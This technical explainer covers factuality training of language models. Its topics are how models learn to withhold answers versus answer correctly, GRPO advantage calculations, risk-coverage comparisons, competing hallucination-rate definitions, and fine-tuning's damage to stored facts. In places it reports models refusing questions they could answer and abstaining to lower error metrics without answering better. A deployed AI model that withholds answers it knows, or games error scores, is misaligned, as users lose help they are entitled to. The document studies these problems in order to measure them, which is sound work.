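# The order in which language models learn to withhold answers and to answer correctly during factuality training

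## Two ways for a model to make fewer factual errors

Language models, which are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, often state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, and factuality training is further training meant to reduce them. The model may learn to answer correctly where it used to be wrong, or it may learn to withhold its answer. Both reduce errors, but a model that withholds its answer is no more useful than before to someone who needs it.

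Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Suppose someone trains this model for factuality and asks again. It could give the right date, give another wrong date, or say something like "I don't know".

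OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper, classifies responses to questions with a single right answer as right, wrong or withheld. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly. Both count withheld answers in the denominator. The right, wrong and withheld shares add up to 100%, so a model can lower its hallucination rate only by answering more questions correctly or withholding more answers.

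The post gives figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and withheld an answer on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and withheld an answer on 52%. So the newer model made about a third as many errors while giving slightly fewer correct answers.

Those are two different models, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report results for a single model before and after training in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and tested it on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Some of their training data came from the training portion of TriviaQA.

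| Share of all questions (%) | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36.5 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Wrong | 61.5 | 27.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 2.0 | 26.2 | 47.0 | 83.6 |

The bottom row should consist mostly of withheld answers. On TriviaQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 33.6 points, while the share of right answers rose by 9.4 points and the share of "neither" rose by 24.2. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 36.9 points, but the share of right answers rose by only 0.3. The two results would look similar if only the hallucination rates were reported.

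All of these are net changes, which can hide questions whose outcomes changed in opposite directions. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) therefore cross-tabulates each question's outcome before training (right, wrong or withheld) against its outcome after, giving nine cells. One cell holds questions that went from wrong to right, another holds those that went from wrong to withheld, and a third holds those that the model used to answer correctly and now declines.

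The model has to learn quite different things for these cells. To get Kalai's birthday right, it must produce one particular date out of 365, and learning that date doesn't help with anyone else's birthday. To withhold the answer instead, it needs a stock sentence that fits any question and some sense of when to use it. It can lower its error count without that sense, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

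Researchers call a withheld answer an abstention, though the category's boundaries are somewhat unclear. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and includes partial cases, where a model declines but then guesses anyway. Yang and colleagues found a few such cases and counted them towards accuracy when the guess was right. The survey also covers safety refusals, which are unrelated to what the model knows. The prompts in *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for what models know, give the model separate labels for "don't know" and for a policy refusal. In factuality training, "abstention" and "refusal" both mean the "don't know" kind.

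### What each stage of training can change

Training usually has three stages, and they do not have equal power over facts and refusals.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. The model learns most of what it knows about the world during this stage, and it learns slowly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process by training small models (44 million parameters by default) on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location, and no fact followed from any other. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then plateaued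 at about the best level possible without knowing anything about the individual people, for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. They began to link particular facts to particular names only after this plateau, and at the same time they began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen.

How often a fact occurs in the training text also matters. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on hallucination for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining is expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. When Wen and colleagues wrote their survey, they found no research on abstention in pretraining.

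In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the model to imitate example responses to questions. A response can state a fact or decline to answer, so in principle this stage can teach either. Facts are harder to teach. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new individuals, the training quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones.

Refusals are easier to train into a model. Yang and colleagues took 8,000 TriviaQA questions and sampled several responses to each from the model itself. If the share of correct responses reached a threshold, they counted the question as known and kept one of the model's own correct responses as the target. Otherwise the target became a fixed apology for not being able to answer. Every factual answer in this data is one the model could already give, so the only new content is the apology and the choice of which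 questions get it. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the same basic recipe in several other works and warns that it can leave a model that refuses too much or one that still hallucinates.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying examples, a grader gives each response a numerical score (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This can raise accuracy substantially on questions whose answers the model can work out. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with rewards for correct final answers and proper format, and the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can't work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday, so the right answer has to appear among its own responses before training can reinforce it,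 whereas "I don't know" can appear in response to any question, especially if the prompt invites it.

A model's refusals may depend on whether the prompt invites them. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues put an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in half of their training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model had learned to refuse when the prompt permitted it, which is a narrower skill than recognising questions it cannot answer.

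### What a model knows, and what nobody could answer

Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its parameters, without documents or a search engine. The knowledge boundary separates questions that the model can answer correctly in at least some samples from those it cannot.

Formal definitions tend to vary the wording of the question instead of drawing repeated samples. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) puts a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) writes this with a set $Q_k$ of all question-and-answer pairs $(q, a)$ that express a fact $k$. The fact lies within the model's parametric boundary if, for at least one pair in the set,

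$$P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. Since nobody can try every phrasing, the survey adds a narrower "outward" boundary around the facts that the model gets right under all the phrasings somebody did try. In the gap between the two lie facts that the model holds but produces only when the question suits it. Training can raise accuracy there without adding a single fact.

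In practice, researchers sample several answers to each question. Wang and colleagues, for instance, counted a question as partly known if the model got it right in some but not all of eight attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly each time, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and the question will appear to lie outside the boundary. Lucky guesses can cause the opposite error, since eight random guesses at a birthday will include the right one about 2% of the time. So the boundary is blurry, and any list of "known" questions depends on how many answers researchers sample.

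Questions outside the boundary can be unknown or unanswerable. Kalai's birthday is unknown to DeepSeek-V3, but other people know it. An unanswerable question, such as a mathematics problem that lacks a necessary condition, has no correct answer. More training might move an unknown question inside the boundary, but the best response to an unanswerable one is to decline or point out the flaw, however much the model is trained.

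Datasets and graders often mix questions that have no answer with questions whose answer the model doesn't know. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), under the heading of unanswerable questions, describe a model that does not know the answer or is unsure of it. Wang and colleagues deliberately made 25% of the problems in the mathematics portion of their training data unanswerable, and MiMo's score on a test of such problems rose from 40.6% to 84.4%. MiMo got better at spotting unanswerable problems, but this score is weak evidence of how well it can tell which facts it knows, such as people's birthdays.

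### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for the reinforcement learning stage, and Wang and colleagues trained with a variant of it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how good a response one should expect. GRPO does without the second model and compares several responses to the same question with each other:

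1. Sample a group of responses to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. Score each response with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
5. Update the parameters so that responses with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely. A limit called clipping keeps any one update from going too far.

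The number that comes out of step 4 is the advantage. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of four responses to the birthday question are right and two are wrong, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right responses get an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and the wrong ones get $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $G - 1$ instead of $G$, which gives advantages of about $\pm 0.87$. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.

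The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all responses in a group are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. If one response among 16 is right, its advantage is about $+3.9$, so GRPO strongly reinforces a correct answer that the model rarely gives. If none are right, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group doesn't move the model towards the right answer, and for questions well outside the knowledge boundary, nearly every group will have no right responses.

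The same calculation applies to abstentions, and their effect depends on how they are scored. If "I don't know" scores 0, like a wrong answer, a guess can never score worse than an abstention, which is why ordinary grading rewards guessing. If an abstention scores even slightly more than a wrong answer, scores can differ within a group that has no correct responses, and the update then favours the abstentions.

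Developers are fairly free to choose when to train a model to answer and when to train it to abstain. The final *DeepSeek-R1* model went through fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each, and a developer could put answers and abstentions in any of those rounds, together or separately. In the MiMo run the hallucination rate fell before accuracy rose, but a single run does not establish a rule, and the order in which a model learns two things need not be the best order in which to train them. It remains to be determined whether a model first learns to withhold answers or to answer correctly, which of the two a developer should train first, and how to tell from a run's curves which one the model is learning.

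## Measure right, wrong and withheld answers separately

Let $T$, $U$ and $F$ be the right, withheld and wrong shares of all questions, so that

$$T + U + F = 1$$

Any fall in wrong answers between two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) equals the combined change in right and withheld answers. In the MiMo run, the change in right answers accounted for 28% of the fall on TriviaQA and less than 1% on SimpleQA.

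Plotting whether each of the three shares rises, falls or stays flat often shows what a model is learning. But most patterns have more than one possible cause, so each needs a check.

| Wrong | Right | Withheld | Usual meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Flat | Up | The model learned only to abstain | Make it answer everything: accuracy is the same as before training |
| Down | Up | Flat or down | It answers better | Make it answer everything: accuracy has risen |
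| Down | Up | Up | It answers better and abstains more | Follow each question, and count errors corrected and errors withheld |
| Down | Down | Up | It refuses questions it can answer | Make it answer everything: accuracy is no lower than before (if it is lower, the model has also lost facts) |
| Up | Up | Down | It guesses more | Set both checkpoints to answer the same share of questions, and compare their errors |
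| Up | Down | Flat or down | It is losing facts | Make it answer everything: accuracy has fallen |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Nothing changed, or changes cancelled out | Follow each question, and look for movement in both directions |

Most of these patterns occur in practice. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions. They reported the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers each time.

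| Training | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| R-Tuning: fine-tuning with "I don't know" on uncertain questions | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| GRPO: 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL: GRPO with +1 for right, 0 for withheld, −1 for wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL, the paper's own method | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

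TruthRL has the lowest hallucination rate here, but its share of right answers fell by 3.8 points, and R-Tuning's fell by 13.9. The GRPO run that rewarded only right answers gained 17.6 points of accuracy and stopped abstaining altogether. Fine-tuning on reference answers also ended abstention, but most of the extra answers were wrong. KARL is the only method in the table that raised both the right and withheld shares, but the increase in right answers accounts for only about a tenth of its fall in errors.

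To measure accuracy when the model has to answer, a developer replaces the line of the prompt that permits "I don't know" with a demand for a best guess, and tests the starting model the same way. Some models will refuse anyway. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts are still an unreliable way to change how often an abstention-trained model answers. It's best to report these refusals separately, because counting them as wrong answers will make the model seem to have forgotten facts that it may only be withholding.

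### What single scores leave out

Zhang and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show the problem with single scores. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so its accuracy is $0.05 \times 0.99 = 4.95\%$ and its hallucination rate is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$. Model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so its accuracy is $0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\%$ and its hallucination rate is $0.80 \times 0.10 = 8\%$. B has higher accuracy and A has a lower hallucination rate, but neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to answer. B might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

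Withholding answers at random can also lower the hallucination rate. Suppose someone replaces a random half of B's answers with "I don't know". B then gets 36% of questions right and 4% wrong. Its hallucination rate has halved, but one in ten of its remaining answers is wrong, the same share as before.

Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstentions. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in accuracy and the same as a right answer in the hallucination rate. A common compromise is accuracy minus hallucination rate, $T - F$, which puts an abstention halfway between the two. Random withholding can improve even this score if a model is wrong more often than it is right. For example, a model with 20% right and 80% wrong answers scores −60, but if it withholds half its answers at random, its score rises to −30.

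Gao and colleagues use a score called Rely, which they take from earlier work:

$$\text{Rely} = (1-U)(1-F) + UT$$

They interpret it as a sliding weight: avoiding errors matters more for a model that answers a lot, and right answers matter more for one that abstains a lot. The formula is simpler than it looks. Since $1 - F = T + U$, it reduces to

$$\text{Rely} = T + U(1-U)$$

This is accuracy plus a bonus that depends only on how often the model abstains. The bonus peaks at 25 points when the model abstains on half the questions. If a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right one is worth 1, an additional abstention is worth $1 - 2U$, where $U$ is the fraction of questions the model abstains on. The first few abstentions therefore add almost as much to the score as right answers do. Once the model abstains on more than half the questions, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers its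 score.

| Score (%) | Model A | Model B | B after the coin toss | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $T$ | 4.95 | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate, $F$ | 0.05 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| $T - F$ | 4.9 | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| Rely | 9.7 | 88 | 60 | 0 |

The choice of composite score also affects real comparisons. On NaturalQuestions, KARL leads TruthRL by 7.0 points on Rely (66.8 to 59.8) but by only 2.6 on $T - F$ (26.0 to 23.4). TruthRL abstained on 53.6% of questions, which is past the point where abstaining more raises Rely.

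*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, defines an F-score as the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, or $2T/(2-U)$. The paper notes that a model can raise this score by guessing when it is only half sure. The threshold is often much lower than 50%, because a guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right.

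In the same tests, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score (38.4 against 35.0), but Claude has a much higher $T - F$ (−7.2 against −22.6). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrects faulty labels and removes redundant questions to make a set of 1,000, but its headline result is still an F-score.

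### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Published hallucination rates use different denominators. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and report the incorrect ones as a share of all questions. This share is $F$, the hallucination rate defined above. A response that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged.

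Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a different denominator. Their benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 expert-level questions and a prompt that tells the model to answer only if it is confident. It also has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. They define the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

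so right answers are missing from the denominator. The result is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right.

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 incorrectly, and withholds 450 answers. Its hallucination rate is 15% by SimpleQA's measure and $150/600 = 25\%$ by AA-Omniscience's. Now suppose it learns the answers to 200 of the questions it had declined to answer, and nothing else changes. SimpleQA's rate stays at 15%, but AA-Omniscience's rises to $150/400 = 37.5\%$, even though the model answers more questions correctly and makes the same number of errors.

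The AA-Omniscience rate works best for comparing models of equal accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both got 39% of questions right, but their rates were 64% and 81%, so they got about 39% and 49% of all questions wrong. The rate can mislead when accuracy is low, because a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, and Jackson and colleagues place it among the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of questions right and 26% of the remaining 84% wrong, which is 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. In a September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

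Multiplying the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate by $1 - T$, where $T$ is accuracy, gives $F$, the share of all questions answered wrongly. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis put the model's accuracy at 61%. It therefore answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, though a casual reader might take the 50% to mean that half its answers were false.

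### Compare models at the same coverage

A fairer comparison uses two numbers. Coverage, $c$, is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk, $r$, is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$c = T + F = 1 - U, \qquad r = \frac{F}{T + F}$$

Model A has 5% coverage and 1% risk, and Model B has 80% coverage and 10% risk. Withholding half of B's answers by coin toss cut its coverage to 40% but left its risk at 10%, so abstaining at random does not lower risk.

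A developer can reduce risk by giving up some coverage, without retraining the model. The model answers every question, a separate confidence estimator rates each answer, and a filter withholds any answer rated below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this selective answering. The rating might be the probability the model assigned to its words, or a measure of how well several sampled responses agree in meaning.

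Suppose a model answers ten questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its first four answers are right, the fifth is wrong, the sixth and seventh are right, and the last three are wrong. If the filter passes only the top four, coverage is 40% and risk is zero. With seven answers the risk is one in seven, or 14%, and with all ten it is 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A good confidence estimator ranks the wrong answers last, which keeps the curve low. If the ratings were useless, the curve would be roughly flat at 40%. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, with lower values being better. It is about 0.15 for these ten answers and about 0.40 for useless ratings.

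A model that learned to abstain during training has no threshold to adjust, so it is a single point on this plot. To compare it with a filtered model at matched coverage, a developer adjusts the filter's threshold until both models answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks. Suppose an abstention-trained model answered 70% of the ten-question model's test with a risk of 12%. The ten-question model has a risk of 14% at that coverage, so the abstention-trained model's advantage would be about 2 points. Comparing it with the ten-question model's 40% risk at full coverage would inflate that advantage to 28 points.

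Comparing KARL and TruthRL on NaturalQuestions requires both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. KARL has 59.4% coverage and 28.1% risk, while TruthRL has 46.4% coverage and 24.8% risk. To match TruthRL on both measures, a filter on KARL's answers would have to remove 13 points of coverage, and about 40% of the removed answers would have to be wrong. That isn't a demanding target, since 28% of all KARL's answers are wrong, but the published figures aren't enough to determine whether a filter would reach it.

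### Split a fall in risk into better answers and better abstentions

Even at matched coverage, a model can have lower risk for two reasons: it produces fewer wrong answers, or it is better at picking which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following each question from before training to after. They start from a model that answers everything. Training then corrects some of its errors, breaks some of its right answers and leads it to withhold others, so

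$$\text{errors left} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{errors withheld}$$

Dividing by the number of questions answered after training, $cN$, turns this into risk:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_0$ is the starting model's risk at full coverage. Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by $cN$. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of withheld answers that were wrong before training. Only these two quantities can differ between methods with the same starting model and coverage.

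For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong before training. After training, it answers 700 and withholds 300. Of the 400 questions it originally got wrong, it now gets 80 right, withholds 240 and still gets 80 wrong. Of the 600 it originally got right, it still gets 510 right, withholds 60 and gets 30 wrong.

| Before training | Right after | Withheld after | Wrong after | Total |
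|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 510 | 60 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong | 80 | 240 | 80 | 400 |
| Total | 590 | 300 | 110 | 1,000 |

There are $400 - (80 - 30) - 240 = 110$ errors left, so the risk is $110/700 = 15.7\%$. In the formula, $r_0/c$ is $0.4/0.7$, or 57.1%. Answering ability is $50/700$, which subtracts 7.1 points. Distinguishing ability is $240/300$, or 80%, which subtracts another 34.3 points when multiplied by $0.3/0.7$.

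The baseline for the 80% is the 40% that random withholding would score here, since 40% of the answers were wrong to begin with. Most of the fall in risk came from abstention. But if a filter on the untrained model also reached 80% at the same coverage, its risk would be $57.1 - 34.3 = 22.9\%$ (before rounding), and the trained model's entire 7.1-point lead would come from better answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared TruthRL with a strong confidence estimator.

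This example also shows why the pattern table needs its column of checks. Accuracy went from 60% to 59%, wrong answers fell from 40% to 11%, and withheld answers rose from none to 30%. The model made a net gain of 50 right answers, but it also began to withhold 60 answers that it had been getting right, so a reader who saw only the curves could conclude that it had learned only to abstain. If the model still knows those 60 answers and would get the other 240 withheld questions wrong, its accuracy when it has to answer everything is 65%, up from 60%.

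The decomposition has some practical limits. The formula for distinguishing ability relies on what the model got wrong before training, so it counts an abstention as good even if the model learned the fact during training and then withheld it. A starting model that already abstains needs a prompt that makes it answer every question, or the counts won't add up. Sampled answers also vary between attempts, so some questions will move between cells even without training. Running the starting model twice and cross-tabulating the results gives a rough estimate of how much movement is noise.

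### Reading a pair of frontier models

Readers of the current rankings have to calculate some of these rates themselves. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, ranks models by $T - F$. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, so it answers $68 - 46 = 22\%$ of questions wrongly. Gemini has a hallucination rate of 11%, so $F = 0.11(1 - T)$. Combined with $T - F = 0.54$, this gives $T = 0.65/1.11$, or about 59%.

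| Approximate share (%) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Withheld or partially correct | 37 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 11 | 69 |
| Risk, if the third row is all withheld | 7 | 24 |

(Gemini's shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable answered about 27 percentage points more of the questions than Gemini. Its share of right answers was about 9 points higher and its share of wrong answers about 17 points higher, so on balance only about a third of the extra answers were right.

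These figures don't show that Fable has more factual knowledge or that Gemini is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If Gemini had to answer as many questions as Fable, it would need to get about 35% of the additional ones right to match Fable's accuracy. If a filter limited Fable to the 63% of questions on which it was most confident, its risk might or might not fall from 24% to near Gemini's 7%. Testing both conclusions would require Gemini's accuracy when it has to answer and Fable's risk-coverage curve. The decomposition doesn't help here because it requires two results for every question and a common starting model.

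Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, which is consistent with guessing more. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the error bars. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, only about half of the additional answers were right.

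### What to log at each checkpoint

A developer who wants to make these comparisons during a run needs a fixed set of questions that are not in the training data, with the same prompts and the same grader throughout. At each checkpoint it is worth logging:

- **The right, withheld and wrong shares.** Average reward is no substitute, because it can keep rising while the model comes to refuse nearly everything.
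- **Risk, alongside coverage.** If risk stays flat while coverage falls, the model is probably abstaining more or less at random.
- **Accuracy when the model has to answer.** This needs a second pass with the prompt that demands a best guess, and a separate count of any refusals that remain.
- **The three shares by prior success rate.** Before training, the developer samples the starting model several times on each question and sorts the questions into groups, such as never right, sometimes right and usually right.

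Small changes in any of these shares may be noise. With 1,000 questions, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. MiMo's gain of 0.3 points on SimpleQA amounts to about 13 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions, or 130, are flawed.

The breakdown by prior success rate shows where the abstentions fall. Suppose a model withholds 300 answers in 1,000. If 270 of them are to questions the starting model never got right, the model has learned to abstain in roughly the right places. If 120 are to questions it usually got right, it is withholding answers it could usually give. Right answers in the "never" group are harder to interpret, because some questions land there only through bad luck in the sampling and will yield right answers later even if training does nothing. The remedy is to sample the starting model again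 on the same groups and measure every checkpoint against that second sample.

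## Find out what the model knows and what new facts cost

Before choosing what to train, a developer should find out how many of a model's errors are on facts it gets right on other attempts and how many are on facts it never learned. Teaching a model a new fact takes many repetitions and can make it get facts wrong that it already knew.

### How a model learns a fact in pretraining

The biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues give a detailed timetable for learning new facts. In their default run, they trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, or about 32 per person. They used 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they trained the model on 20 templates and tested it on the other five, so it could not pass by repeating sentences from training.

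During the plateau, the model did no better than the best possible guesses based only on how common each answer is. With 100 possible majors and 200 universities, such guesses would be right about 1% of the time for a person's major and about 0.5% of the time for their university. The plateau lasts longer with more people, plausibly because the model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can link the details to that person.

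The model was still changing during the plateau. Language models use attention, a mechanism that carries information from one word to another, to take a person's name into account when predicting the next word. Zucchet and colleagues trained one model, then trained a new one from scratch using the first model's attention patterns in place of its own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from step 500 or step 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because the early model gives words like "majored in" attention that would otherwise go to the name. So accuracy can stay flat while the model builds what it needs to recall facts. This is less likely to explain a flat accuracy curve in factuality training, since a pretrained model can already look up facts by name.

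The researchers tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data to measure its overconfidence about them. Shortly after the plateau, its predictions about these people became worse than the ideal guesser's because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data. Later training could use this difference in confidence to teach the model when to abstain, which it can only learn if its internal state differs between the two groups.

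When the model trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone, the plateau was shorter and the model learned more. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. An ordinary run on only 83,000 people reached 97.7% accuracy on those people, which is equivalent to about 63% of the full 128,000.

Larger models also learn skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks about every 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The models learned copying and simple coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) early, followed by changing letter case, then changing word forms, then tasks that need knowledge,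 such as translation. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Tasks that chain simpler ones appeared no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases.

The models agreed much less when the researchers set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach 80% of a poor final score early without being able to do the task. The suite tests skills such as retrieval, logic and arithmetic rather than abstention, so it doesn't settle whether abstention comes before accuracy. But anyone who claims that abstention comes first should state the thresholds used for abstention and accuracy.

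### What new facts do to old ones

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. Accuracy on the original people stayed above zero, so some of the old knowledge survived.

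Fine-tuning worked much better on people who were already in the pretraining data. In another experiment, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people, and after pretraining the model got about half of the facts about the less frequent group right. Fine-tuning on that group raised this to nearly 70% with no rapid collapse. It seems far easier to strengthen a half-learned fact than to add a new one.

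Evidence from a full-size language model came earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, and questions built from Wikidata entries, such as "Where was [E] born?". They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, which always follows the most probable next piece of text, and 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows:

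- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right under every prompt.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right under some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one random sample is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

Of the 81,700 training questions, 27,673 (34%) were Unknown. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with their correct answers, varying the share of Unknown ones. Performance on separate development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples.

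Test accuracy fell as the model learned the Unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In a run with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the coefficient there was smaller ($-3.0$).

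Training on one category at a time shows where the losses fall.

| Training questions | HighlyKnown test questions right, best stopping point (%) | After 50 passes (%) | All test questions right, best stopping point (%) | After 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
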